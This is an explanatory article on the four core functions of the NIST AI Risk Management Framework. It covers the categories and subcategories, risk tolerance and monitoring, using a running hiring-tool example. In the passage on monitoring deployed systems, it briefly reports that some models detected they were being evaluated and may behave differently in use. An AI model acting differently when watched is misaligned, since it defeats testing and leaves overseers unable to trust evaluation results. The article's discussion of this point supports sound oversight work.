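# The NIST AI RMF core functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

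## What is the AI RMF Core, and how do its four functions fit together?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. NIST released version 1.0, which is still the current version, on January 26, 2023, and describes its use as voluntary. The second half of the document, the Core, divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Roughly, an organization sets its policies and responsibilities under Govern, works out what a particular system is for and what could go wrong with it under Map, tests for those problems under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage.

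### Origin and legal status

Congress ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years from January 1, 2021 to work with other public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and required the director to update it periodically. Congress also listed what the framework must contain, including methods for assessing systems and mitigating their risks, case studies, and common definitions for properties such as safety, privacy, fairness and bias. It barred NIST from requiring particular technology products. The section does not penalize organizations for ignoring the framework or empower NIST to check who follows it. Version 1.0 does not include the case studies, which NIST lists among its priorities in a companion Roadmap.

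NIST began developing the framework with a public request for information in July 2021 and a workshop that October. In December it set out its plan in *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). It released an initial draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), in March 2022 and a second draft under the same title that August. According to the framework's page in NIST's online resource center, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months.

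The concept paper proposed three components, which NIST took from its earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy: the Core; profiles, which adapt the Core to a sector, a technology or one organization's situation; and implementation tiers, which would help an organization judge whether its processes and resources were sufficient for its risks. NIST left the tiers out of the March 2022 draft, noting that it might add them later if stakeholders found them helpful. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has only the Core and profiles, so it has no scale for grading an organization. The closest substitute is to compare a "current profile" with a "target profile", both of which the organization writes itself.

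### Functions, categories and subcategories

The four functions are the top-level groups of activity. Each function is divided into categories of related outcomes, and each category is divided into subcategories of more specific outcomes. NIST numbers them, so Map 1.5 is the fifth subcategory in the first category under Map. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), it reads: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

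That sentence is typical of the 72. It describes an outcome and leaves the organization to decide who will achieve it, how, and how thoroughly. The organization also has to set its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, because NIST expressly declines to prescribe one. Suggestions for reaching the outcomes are in the Playbook, NIST's online companion to the Core.

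| Function | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 |
| Map | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 19 | 72 |

Measure has the most subcategories because one of its categories, Measure 2, has 13. Most of them address what NIST calls the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST warns that these characteristics can conflict, as when a technique that protects privacy reduces accuracy, and that measuring such a tradeoff does not determine how to resolve it.

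The Core covers a wide range of technology, including credit-scoring models and chatbots. NIST defines an AI system as any engineered or machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

### How the functions depend on one another

According to the framework's *Executive Summary* (NIST, 2023), Govern applies to all stages of an organization's risk management, while organizations can apply Map, Measure and Manage to particular systems at particular stages. A hospital group with thirty AI tools would need one set of policies, one inventory and one chain of responsibility, but it might go through Map, Measure and Manage separately for each tool.

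NIST moved Govern from last to first in the list of functions during drafting. In the concept paper, NIST said it put Govern last to stress that governance is a continual requirement, since good governance at the start is of little use if it lapses as the system evolves. Govern was still last in the March 2022 draft. It comes first in version 1.0, but NIST still wants it to be part of the other three functions, and some subcategories make the link explicit. Under Map 3.5, for instance, an organization defines how humans will oversee a system, in accordance with the policies it made under Govern.

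Map supplies context, which is needed because organizations divide up the work on an AI system. NIST calls anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system an AI actor, and points out that the actors in charge of one part often cannot see or control the other parts. The organization that builds a system, called the developer, may not know how customers will use it. The organization that puts the system to use, called the deployer, may not know how the developer tested it, or may not notice that its own use carries risks the developer never considered.

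A company that buys software to rank job applicants, for example, would use Map to write down the tool's purpose, the people it affects and the ways it could harm them, with the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. NIST defines risk by likelihood and magnitude but gives no formula for combining them. By the end of Map, the company should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, and it may well decide not to.

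In Measure, the organization tests the risks it identified in Map. NIST calls this work TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It depends closely on Map, and eight of the 13 subcategories in Measure 2 contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". If the company never wrote down that its ranking tool might disadvantage older applicants, it could work through the subcategory on fairness and bias without testing for age bias. The main safeguard against such gaps is Measure 3.1, under which organizations keep looking for risks they did not anticipate. NIST acknowledges that not every risk can be measured, and under Measure 1.1 an organization documents the ones it will not or cannot measure.

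Under Manage, the organization acts on what it has learned. It decides whether development or deployment should proceed, ranks the risks, and responds to the high-priority ones, which can mean mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting them. The risk left over is called residual risk, which NIST defines in two ways that do not quite agree. The first part of the framework uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", but Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If a safeguard halves the rate of wrongful rejections, the remaining half counts as residual risk under the ISO definition, but a reader of Manage 1.4 might leave it out because the company did mitigate that risk. The ISO definition is therefore safer to use.

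The four functions depend closely on one another, as the use of risk tolerance shows. Under Govern 1.3, an organization uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management a system needs. But it determines and documents that tolerance under Map 1.5, and most users would start Map only after Govern. Under Measure 2.6, it then has to show that the system's residual risk stays within the tolerance, and that risk depends on the treatments it chose under Manage. An organization therefore can't satisfy all of these subcategories by going through the functions once in order from Govern to Manage.

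### Order and iteration

NIST says the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and are not necessarily an ordered set of steps. Depending on their resources and capabilities, some organizations may select from the categories and subcategories, while others may apply them all. Once a governance structure is in place, an organization may perform the functions in any order. NIST expects most users to start with Map after Govern, then continue to Measure or Manage. Going directly from Map to Manage lets an organization respond to a risk it has not yet measured.

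Because organizations choose which subcategories to use, two companies can both truthfully say they use the AI RMF and have hardly a subcategory in common. Outsiders therefore learn little from the claim unless a company also says which subcategories it chose and what it did about them. In the March 2022 draft, NIST warned against using the framework to certify an AI system. Version 1.0 doesn't repeat that warning, but it also has no pass mark for certifying a system.

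NIST also wants the process to be iterative, "with cross-referencing between functions as necessary". The subcategories make this concrete by allowing the results of later work to change earlier work. The hiring tool illustrates two ways this can happen.

Suppose that some months after launch the tool begins to favor applications written by another AI system, which nobody had foreseen. The company notices this through the tracking it set up under Measure 3.1 and responds with its Manage 2.3 procedure for previously unknown risks. The company then needs to add the risk to its map, with a likelihood and a magnitude (Map 5.1), and then choose a metric for it (Measure 1.1). In the concept paper, NIST described this return to Map explicitly, writing that Manage should include tracking risks "not enumerated initially" and a process for adding them to the list. In version 1.0, NIST omitted this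 note and instead told users to continue applying Map as risks and potential impacts evolve.

Feedback can also correct the company's estimate of a risk it already knew about. Suppose the company judged before launch that the tool would rarely reject well-qualified people. Its monitoring plan under Manage 4.1 includes a way for applicants to appeal, and far more appeals succeed than it expected. Map 5.1 lists feedback from outsiders as one basis for estimating likelihood, so the company should raise its estimate. Since organizations rank risks by impact and likelihood under Manage 1.2, the higher estimate moves wrongful rejection up the list, and it may lead the company to reconsider under Manage 1.1 whether to keep using the tool.

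Both paths depend on someone whose job is to read the appeals or the monitoring data and who has the authority to change a decision already made. An organization assigns such jobs under Govern.

### A text under revision

NIST calls the AI RMF a living document. A minor revision would produce version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0, and NIST planned a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. The White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 tasked NIST with revising the framework, in NIST's summary, "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST has announced that a revised version is in progress, but it had not issued one by early December 2026.

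As NIST reports it, the instruction lists three subjects but no subcategories, so readers can only infer which passages will change. Some of the subjects require much more guesswork than others.

References to diversity, equity and inclusion are clear candidates for removal. Govern 3 opens with the words "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", which seem unlikely to stay. Govern 3.1, on decisions informed by a diverse team, and Map 1.2, on demographic diversity among the people who establish context, are also likely candidates. So are several passages outside the Core, including an appendix that lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among those who design AI systems. It is uncertain how much NIST will cut. Govern 3.1 mentions disciplines, experience and expertise alongside demographics, so NIST could delete a few words and keep the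 rest. If it deleted all of Govern 3, it would have to move Govern 3.2, on human oversight of AI systems, and the Core would no longer have 19 categories.

Version 1.0 has less to remove on the other two subjects. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear in its running text. The closest match to climate change in the Core is Measure 2.12, which addresses the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. NIST might decide that the instruction covers Measure 2.12, or it might leave it alone.

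Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias, which are not among the three subjects. They also have stronger legal protection than diversity, because Congress named both in the list of properties that the framework must define, and an executive plan cannot repeal that list. Until the new text appears, it is helpful to give the version when citing a subcategory by number.

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the statutory definition of AI still stands and agencies need not rewrite existing documents. NIST's topic page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". New drafts follow the order, and Hamin and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning* about the security of "SI systems", meaning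 AI systems.

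## What do Govern and Map ask an organization to do?

Govern and Map contain 37 of the Core's 72 subcategories, and an organization can carry out nearly all of them before running any tests. Most of the work is making decisions and writing them down, once for all the organization's AI work under Govern and again for each system under Map. NIST seldom specifies what record would prove that an organization has achieved an outcome, but the Playbook pages for the two functions, NIST's *Govern* and *Map*, list questions whose answers an organization can document.

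### The six Govern categories

Govern 1, on policies and process, has seven subcategories. In the first five, the organization finds out which laws apply to its AI systems (1.1), writes the trustworthiness characteristics into its policies (1.2), decides how much risk management each system needs (1.3), sets up transparent controls (1.4) and schedules reviews of the whole process (1.5). The legal work can be difficult because some techniques for reducing bias rely on demographic data, which NIST points out could conflict with laws against intentional discrimination. A written policy is weak evidence that an organization follows these practices, and dated reviews that led to changes are better evidence. For each system, NIST suggests a standard file that includes the business justification, the alternatives considered, the training data, the test results and contact details for the people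 involved.

Under Govern 1.6, the organization keeps an inventory of its AI systems. NIST describes this as an organized database, which might hold documentation, incident response plans and the names of responsible staff. It should help staff answer questions about a single model, such as when someone last refreshed it, and about all the models together, such as how many people they affect. NIST prefers a list of every system, but suggests listing at least those that are high-risk or used in high-stakes settings. This minimum list can miss risky systems, because somebody has to know about a system before they can judge its risk, and a department may have bought software without noticing that it ranks people. An organization can check its inventory by looking through purchasing records for AI products that are missing from it.

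Govern 1.7 covers decommissioning. Deleting a model can destroy evidence that a court or regulator later needs, and other systems may depend on its output. NIST therefore suggests policies on moving to a replacement, on where and how long to store retired systems, and on keeping related material such as past predictions and passwords. Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking tool retires it in March, and a rejected applicant sues in September. To explain the rejection, the company will probably need the applicant's data, the score and the version of the model that produced it. If the vendor runs the tool on its own servers, the company can't store the model and would need a contract that guarantees access to old versions. A good decommissioning record would show who approved the shutdown, what the company kept and until when.

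Govern 2 is about accountability. The organization documents roles and lines of communication (2.1) and trains its staff and partners (2.2). NIST suggests separating the people who test a system from those who build it, partly because a team that has spent months on a project may be reluctant to find fault with it.

Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. According to the Playbook, they can declare the organization's risk tolerances and delegate authority and resources to each level of management. Some organizations also give a designated officer a budget and staff to manage these risks. A signed decision in which an executive accepted or refused a stated risk would be much stronger evidence of executive responsibility than an AI officer on the organization chart, especially if the decision came with a budget for the work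 that followed. Executives also need to be told about the risks. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on technology risk in general, recommends combining risk registers, which are running lists of known risks, into a single profile for the whole enterprise.

Govern 3 covers workforce diversity (3.1), whose wording may soon change, and human oversight (3.2). Under Govern 3.2, the organization distinguishes the people who use a system from those who oversee it. For example, a recruiter who reads a hiring tool's ranking is a user, while someone who checks whether recruiters follow the ranking too readily is an overseer and needs different training. Separate job descriptions and proficiency standards would show that the organization has made this distinction.

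Govern 4 covers risk culture, the hardest of the six Govern categories to document. Under Govern 4.1, NIST suggests "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have the authority to change them. Minutes showing that a reviewer's objection delayed or altered a system would be good evidence of this. The organization also records the potential impacts of its systems and communicates about them, often through impact assessments (4.2), and arranges to test systems, spot incidents and share information about those incidents (4.3). NIST acknowledges in *Framing Risk* (2023) that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the necessary culture or incentives.

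Govern 5 covers engagement with people outside the team that built or deployed the system. The organization collects their feedback (5.1) and regularly incorporates "adjudicated feedback" into the system (5.2). NIST doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means feedback that somebody has made a decision about. A log of complaints with a decision and a reason beside each would cover both subcategories. It would also help the organization answer a charge of "participation washing", NIST's term for a risk that arises when engagement is merely consultative.

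Govern 6 extends these arrangements to third parties. Under Govern 6.1, the organization has policies on the risks of outside software and data, including intellectual property infringement. NIST suggests requiring thorough testing, clear instructions for use, and information about a supplier's training data and the system's limitations. Contracts and test reports would show whether the organization obtained them.

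Under Govern 6.2, the organization prepares for failures in third-party data or AI systems that it considers high-risk. The Playbook suggests only that it consider backups for vital systems and check that incident response plans cover third-party systems. A usable plan needs more detail, such as who can order a manual review if the ranking tool fails on the day 4,000 applications arrive, how many people the review would take and when to postpone the deadline. If a vendor's model update shifts the rankings, nothing will appear to have failed, so the plan should also name someone to compare rankings before and after each update.

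It is still unclear who should do what after an incident. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Its bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. For now, a deployer would do well to specify in its contract who must report a failure, to whom, and how quickly.

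### What developers and deployers each know

A contract can also help a deployer obtain information that it needs for Map. NIST argues that an AI system's impacts are hard to anticipate because each participant sees only part of the system, and decisions at one stage change the consequences of decisions at another. A developer's early choices about a system's purpose can alter its behavior and capabilities. The people who later use the system, and those it affects, can change the impact of that behavior, which can undermine good intentions at the earlier stage.

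The work is also divided. In an appendix on who does what, NIST assigns the system's underlying assumptions, data collection and description of the data to design, and model building to development. Piloting the system, checking that it works with older systems and complying with regulations belong to deployment. For a system bought from a vendor, the typical division looks roughly like this:

| Subject | What the developer can know | What the deployer can know |
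|---|---|---|
| Purpose and setting (Map 1.1) | The uses it designed and tested the system for | The actual users, workplace and local law |
| Knowledge limits (Map 2.2) | Gaps in the training data, conditions in which tests went badly | Whether its own cases fall within those limits |
| Human oversight (Map 3.5) | The explanations and override controls it built in | Who reviews outputs, with how much time and authority |
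| Components (Map 4) | Where its data and models came from | What it has connected the system to |
| Impacts (Map 5.1) | Error rates in its own tests | How many people an error reaches, and what it costs them |

A vendor may know, for example, that its training data includes few applicants over 60, and the company may know that one of its vacancies mostly attracts retired people. Somebody has to put the two facts together to foresee the problem. This may not happen if the developer doesn't disclose how it measured risk, if its measures don't match the deployer's, or if the two tolerate different amounts of risk. A deployer that overlooks the risks of its own use may also not know what to ask.

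### The five Map categories

Under Map 1, the organization establishes the context of a system. Map 1.1 covers its intended purpose, the setting, the users and their expectations, the applicable laws and norms, and the potential effects on people and the planet. For a tool that ranks job applicants, a good entry would go beyond that description and specify which jobs and countries the tool covers, whether it can reject anyone without a recruiter's involvement, and which employment laws apply. NIST warns that even highly accurate systems can cause harm, and that organizations should expect people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools. The entry might also mention that a manager could try to use the scores to choose whom to lay off. Only the company using the tool can describe its setting, though the vendor can describe the purpose it designed the tool for.

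The rest of Map 1 covers the people who establish the context (1.2, also affected by the pending revision), the organization's mission and the system's business value (1.3 and 1.4), risk tolerance (1.5) and system requirements (1.6). A list of requirements agreed with the people who will build and use the system would be evidence for Map 1.6.

Under Map 2, the organization categorizes the system. It defines the task and the method, such as a classifier or a generative model (Map 2.1), and documents the system's knowledge limits (Map 2.2). Outside these limits, roughly speaking, there is no good reason to trust the system's output. If the vendor trained its tool on résumés from American office workers, foreign qualifications and manual trades might fall outside the limits. The vendor is best placed to document them, and the company then has to check them against the people who actually apply.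 Map 2.2 also covers how people will use and oversee the output, because they may trust it too much or too little. NIST expects later testing to confirm and refine the limits.

Under Map 2.3, the organization documents the scientific basis of the system and its tests. One of NIST's examples is "hireability", which nobody can observe directly, so a developer has to substitute something observable, such as past hiring decisions. If those decisions were biased, the tool may reproduce the bias. The organization should record what the substitute is and why it is reasonable.

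Map 3 covers capabilities, benefits and costs. The organization sets out the expected benefits (3.1), which NIST suggests comparing with human performance, and the potential costs of errors, including non-financial costs (3.2). The Playbook lists four questions about these costs: who could be harmed, what could be harmed, when and how. Map 3.3 covers the scope of use. NIST recommends considering a narrow scope, because a chatbot that follows templates is easier to map and test than one that talks to the public about anything. Under Map 3.4, the organization defines how proficient operators need to be. NIST notes that physicians who use an AI system don't need to become data scientists, since the point is to use their medical expertise.

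Under Map 3.5, the organization defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight, so a promise that a person will review the output isn't enough. For high-stakes systems, NIST considers it vital to evaluate how well these processes work before deployment. The company could take applications that the tool had wrongly ranked low, mix them into the recruiters' ordinary work and count how many the recruiters catch. Recruiters who have thirty seconds per application may not catch many. The vendor can build in explanations and a way to override the ranking, but the company controls the recruiters' time and training, and whether they get into trouble for disagreeing with the tool. In the framework's appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST acknowledges that researchers need to study how far people are empowered and motivated to challenge AI output. It adds that some systems, such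 as models for video compression, may not need human oversight.

Under Map 4, the organization examines the components of the system, including third-party data and software. It needs a method for mapping their technical and legal risks (4.1) and a record of its internal controls for them (4.2). A list of components with the source, license and controls for each would meet much of this need. Some entries may be hard to fill in because, according to NIST, pre-trained models often have undisclosed origins. NIST suggests treating a third party that prevents or hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk, so a vendor's refusal to answer also belongs in the record.

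Under Map 5.1, the organization documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, whether harmful or beneficial. It can draw on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. The framework has no formula for combining the two, but in the Playbook NIST describes a typical approach:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

Suppose the company rates impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get a score. It gives the wrongful rejection of a qualified applicant an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, for a score of 12. A leak of every applicant's records gets an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, for a score of 5. Wrongful rejection ranks higher, but multiplying the ratings treats them as quantities. A leak might be a hundred times as harmful as one wrongful rejection, and a five-point scale can't show that. Recording both ratings next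 to the score and defining what each rating means is safer. NIST also recommends using the same scale for all of an organization's AI systems, so that people can compare the systems.

The estimate needs information from both the vendor and the company. If the vendor's tests show that the tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, and the company expects 10,000 qualified applicants, about 200 people will lose their chance at a job, provided the test results hold for the company's applicants. Under Map 5.2, the organization assigns people to keep collecting feedback on such effects, since the first estimate may be wrong.

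### The first go/no-go decision

After Map, an organization makes an initial decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The developer and the deployer each make their own decision. For example, a company may have good reason not to buy a ranking tool even if the vendor had good reason to build it.

Part of the decision is whether the task needs AI at all. NIST holds all AI actors jointly responsible for determining whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for a given purpose. The Playbook suggests identifying alternatives that would lead to more trustworthy outcomes, including mostly manual methods. The company might find that a short form with questions about required licenses removes most unsuitable applications, and that two recruiters can read the rest. It could record any alternatives it rejects, and its reasons, to show that it considered whether AI was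 needed.

NIST's Playbook adds that the decision can take stakeholders' views into account but should remain independent of their financial or reputational interests. This is a demanding standard for a developer that sells the system. The Playbook also says that an organization may consider not proceeding with the system (a "no-go") if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult.

All of this is easy to overlook during Map, because none of its 18 subcategories mentions the go/no-go decision or alternatives to AI. Those come up only later, in Manage 1.1 and Manage 2.1 respectively. An organization could therefore work through every Map subcategory while assuming that it would use AI. In 2022, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) commented on NIST's second draft and asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy AI systems at all, including on alternatives. The Playbook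 does contain some, but in mild terms. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, describes Map as recommending that organizations pursue non-AI solutions when these are more trustworthy. That goes a little further than the Playbook, in which NIST suggests identifying and considering such solutions but doesn't tell organizations to choose them.

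### Who sets the risk tolerance?

The go/no-go decision also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which NIST leaves to the organization. The organization documents its risk tolerance under Map 1.5 and applies it under Govern 1.3, but neither provision contains a number or a minimum standard.

A risk tolerance is useful only if it is specific enough to tell when it has been exceeded. NIST suggests identifying a maximum level of risk above which the organization will not deploy a system, or will retire it early. For example, the company might decide to suspend its tool if audits show that it wrongly rejects more than 2% of qualified applicants. Saying only that it "has a low tolerance for unfairness" would not commit the company to any action. Tolerances can also vary between systems, and elsewhere in the Playbook NIST advises giving more oversight to systems with lower tolerances.

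The Playbook also refers to assigning systems to "risk tolerance levels" based on the impact and likelihood of harm. The term can be confusing because these levels describe how risky a system is, not how much risk the organization will accept. An organization should record the two separately. Otherwise, when a system turns out to be riskier than expected, staff might move it to a higher "tolerance level" and carry on.

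NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, mainly because acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and the use. An error rate that hardly matters in a film recommender could be intolerable in cancer screening. NIST adds that organizations have different priorities and resources, and that tolerances are likely to change along with technology, policies and norms. It says organizations should follow existing regulations and guidelines on risk, and define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. NIST also concedes that while tolerances remain hard to specify, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

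A lax organization can satisfy the literal text of Map 1.5. For example, a company could do so by documenting that it tolerates the wrongful rejection of 30% of qualified applicants. It has an incentive to do this because the applicants bear most of the harm. An organization sets its tolerance with its own objectives in mind, but NIST notes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities. The ACLU raised a related concern in its 2022 comment, asking NIST to address the incentives of profit-seeking organizations and the differences in how much risk societies tolerate.

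The framework's best safeguard against an organization tolerating too much risk is a rule about when to stop. NIST writes that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, or catastrophic risk, development and deployment should cease safely until the organization can manage them sufficiently. An organization that followed this rule would have to stop in such cases whatever tolerance it had written down. But the rule is in the first half of the document, outside the Core, and the organization itself judges whether a harm is severe or significant. The rule is therefore a reasonable safeguard against extreme recklessness, but a company that is merely lax, such as one that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, might never conclude that the rule applied to it.

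A stronger check has to come from outside the organization, through law or supervision. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). It covers many of the same subjects as Govern and Map, including defined purposes, risk classification, human oversight, vendors and operational resilience. Its risk tiers are only illustrative, but an outside examiner can ask why a bank put a system in a low tier. Many employers that buy a hiring tool have no such examiner, and unless a law or contract sets a limit, their own written risk tolerance may be the only one that applies.

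## What do Measure and Manage ask an organization to do?

Measure and Manage contain the other 35 subcategories, which come into play if an organization decides after Map to go ahead with a system.

### Choosing metrics and assessors

Under Measure 1.1, an organization picks metrics for the risks it identified under Map, starting with the most significant. Without that rule, people tend to start with whatever is easiest to count. For example, a vendor can compute a hiring tool's accuracy on old applications in minutes, but finding out whether the tool discourages disabled people from applying might take months, and the budget may run out before that work is done.

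NIST's online catalog, *AI Metrics and Measurement Methods*, can help an organization choose metrics. It links each metric to a trustworthiness characteristic and to stages in a system's life. One entry, "adversariality", is the percentage of randomly chosen viewpoints from which an image classifier misidentifies an object in the way an attacker intended. Good metrics are harder to find for some characteristics than for others. NIST has run hundreds of AI evaluations, typically of accuracy and robustness, but says measurements of bias, interpretability and transparency are still under investigation.

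Some risks will therefore go unmeasured. The organization documents these under Measure 1.1, and should separate the risks it cannot measure from those it chooses not to measure. An executive can reverse a decision to skip a measurement to save money, but researchers would need to develop a missing method. A useful entry would give the reason the risk is unmeasured, the person who accepted that reason and a date for reviewing it. Under Measure 3.2, the organization considers other ways to track risks that it has no good metric for. The employer could, for instance, ask disability groups what their members think of the tool.

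Regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both (Measure 1.3). NIST suggests the same separation of testers from builders under Govern 2. But colleagues from another team are enough, and a company that bought its system meets the standard almost automatically because none of its staff built it, though the manager who championed the purchase would still be a poor choice of assessor. The organization also consults users, outside experts and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which a company that tolerates a lot of risk could use to justify consulting nobody.

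### The 13 evaluations in Measure 2

| Subject | Subcategories | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the tests | 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.13 | Documents test sets, metrics and tools; protects human subjects; tests in conditions like those of real use; evaluates whether its tests work |
| Performance and safety | 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 | Monitors the system in production; demonstrates that it is valid, reliable and safe |
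| Security and privacy | 2.7, 2.10 | Evaluates resistance to attack; examines privacy risk |
| Accountability and explanation | 2.8, 2.9 | Examines risks to transparency and accountability; explains the model and interprets its output in context |
| Wider effects | 2.11, 2.12 | Evaluates fairness and bias; assesses environmental impact, which the pending revision may drop |

Under Measure 2.5 and 2.6, the organization has to demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe. For security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact, it only has to assess the system and document the results. A company that tested its hiring tool, found a strong bias against older applicants and documented the finding would have satisfied Measure 2.11. It would not have to decide whether to use the tool until the Manage function.

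Measure 2.6, which covers safety, is also the only one of the 13 under which an organization compares a result with its risk tolerance, though the comparison makes just as much sense for privacy or fairness. The organization also shows that the system can "fail safely", particularly outside its knowledge limits. A hiring tool could do this by sending an application with an unfamiliar foreign diploma to a recruiter without ranking it.

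### How NIST now proposes to design the tests

The Core lists what to evaluate but has no method for building an evaluation. NIST published a draft method on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 6. The draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is meant for anything from statistical models to AI agents, so it has no standard set of tests. Each organization assembles its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, from "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure.

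*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. To evaluate its hiring tool this way, the employer would first articulate what it needs to know, which might be whether good applicants still get interviews once recruiters have seen the ranking. It would then define what to measure and construct the tests, perhaps a run on past applications and a two-week trial with recruiters using the tool. Next it would run the tests and collect the data. In the last stage it would work out what the results mean for its decision and where they fall short. The trial might show that the tool works for office jobs but include too few warehouse applicants to support any conclusion about them.

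The order of the stages makes it harder for an organization to adopt a convenient benchmark first and find a purpose for it later. According to Marks, a governance and risk consultant, NIST also warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A vendor that tunes its model to a well-known benchmark may raise the model's score without improving how it performs in real use. NIST's remedy is to combine several kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests.

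Marks would want to know what an evaluation left out before relying on it, and whether a vendor's test results apply to the buyer's intended use. Both are good questions for a deployer, which often has nothing else to rely on. But a draft this flexible cannot give the deployer a minimum standard to hold the vendor to. NIST took a similar approach in its outline for an international standard on TEVV, which leaves out specific prescriptions because methods are changing so fast.

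### Tracking risks and checking the measurements

Tests before release can miss many problems. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Organizations therefore also need Measure 2.4, which covers monitoring in production, and Measure 3, which covers tracking risks over time.

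There is less agreement on how to monitor AI systems. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary, but validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage. Participants had not settled how often to monitor, how much of the work to automate or how to avoid burdening users. An organization that writes "continuous monitoring" in its plan therefore still has most of these decisions to make.

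Under Measure 3.3, the organization gives the people affected by an AI system a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and builds their feedback into its evaluation metrics. Appeals probably undercount errors, since a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Reading a random sample of rejections would give a better estimate of how many were wrong.

Under Measure 4, the organization checks the measurements themselves. It connects them to the setting where people use the system (4.1), asks domain experts whether the results show that the system performs as intended (4.2), and uses field data and consultation to identify improvements and declines in performance (4.3). This work overlaps with Measures 1.2 and 2.13, so one regular review could cover all of them. Suppose the vendor's test found that the tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, but experienced recruiters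 who reread a sample put the figure at 6%. The company should find out whether the applicants have changed or the test was poor before it relies on the next result.

### Deciding whether to proceed, and what to do about the risks

Under Manage 1.1, the organization uses the test results to determine whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The earlier go/no-go decision, made after Map, rested on expectations, so the results could well reverse it. By then the organization may have paid for a license and trained its staff, which makes it harder to stop. It would help to write down beforehand which results would end the project.

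If the project continues, the organization ranks its risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods" (Manage 1.2). Considering resources is sensible because a moderate risk may be worth fixing at once if the fix takes few resources. But a grave risk could also drop down the list because nobody knows how to treat it, when the lack of a treatment is a reason to reconsider the system. It is safer to rank by impact and likelihood first, then note where resources changed the order. Under Manage 2.1, the organization also weighs the resources it needs against workable alternatives that don't use AI.

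For high-priority risks it then plans a response, and Manage 1.3 names four options. For the risk that the hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified people, they might look like this:

- Mitigate: a recruiter reads every application that the tool ranks near the cutoff.
- Transfer: the vendor agrees by contract to pay the legal costs of wrongful rejections.
- Avoid: the company doesn't use the tool for jobs where it tested badly.
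- Accept: the company goes ahead, and a named executive signs the reasons.

Transferring a risk moves only part of it. The vendor may pay the company's lawyers, but the applicant still doesn't get the job.

Under Manage 1.4, the organization documents whatever risk is left. The subcategory defines residual risk awkwardly, and its wording leaves a gap because it covers only risks to "downstream acquirers" and "end users". In hiring, the acquirer is the employer and the end user is arguably the recruiter, so the rejected applicant may be neither. An organization should document risks to such people anyway. It should also consider publishing the record, because Manage 1.4 doesn't require it to show the record to anyone outside.

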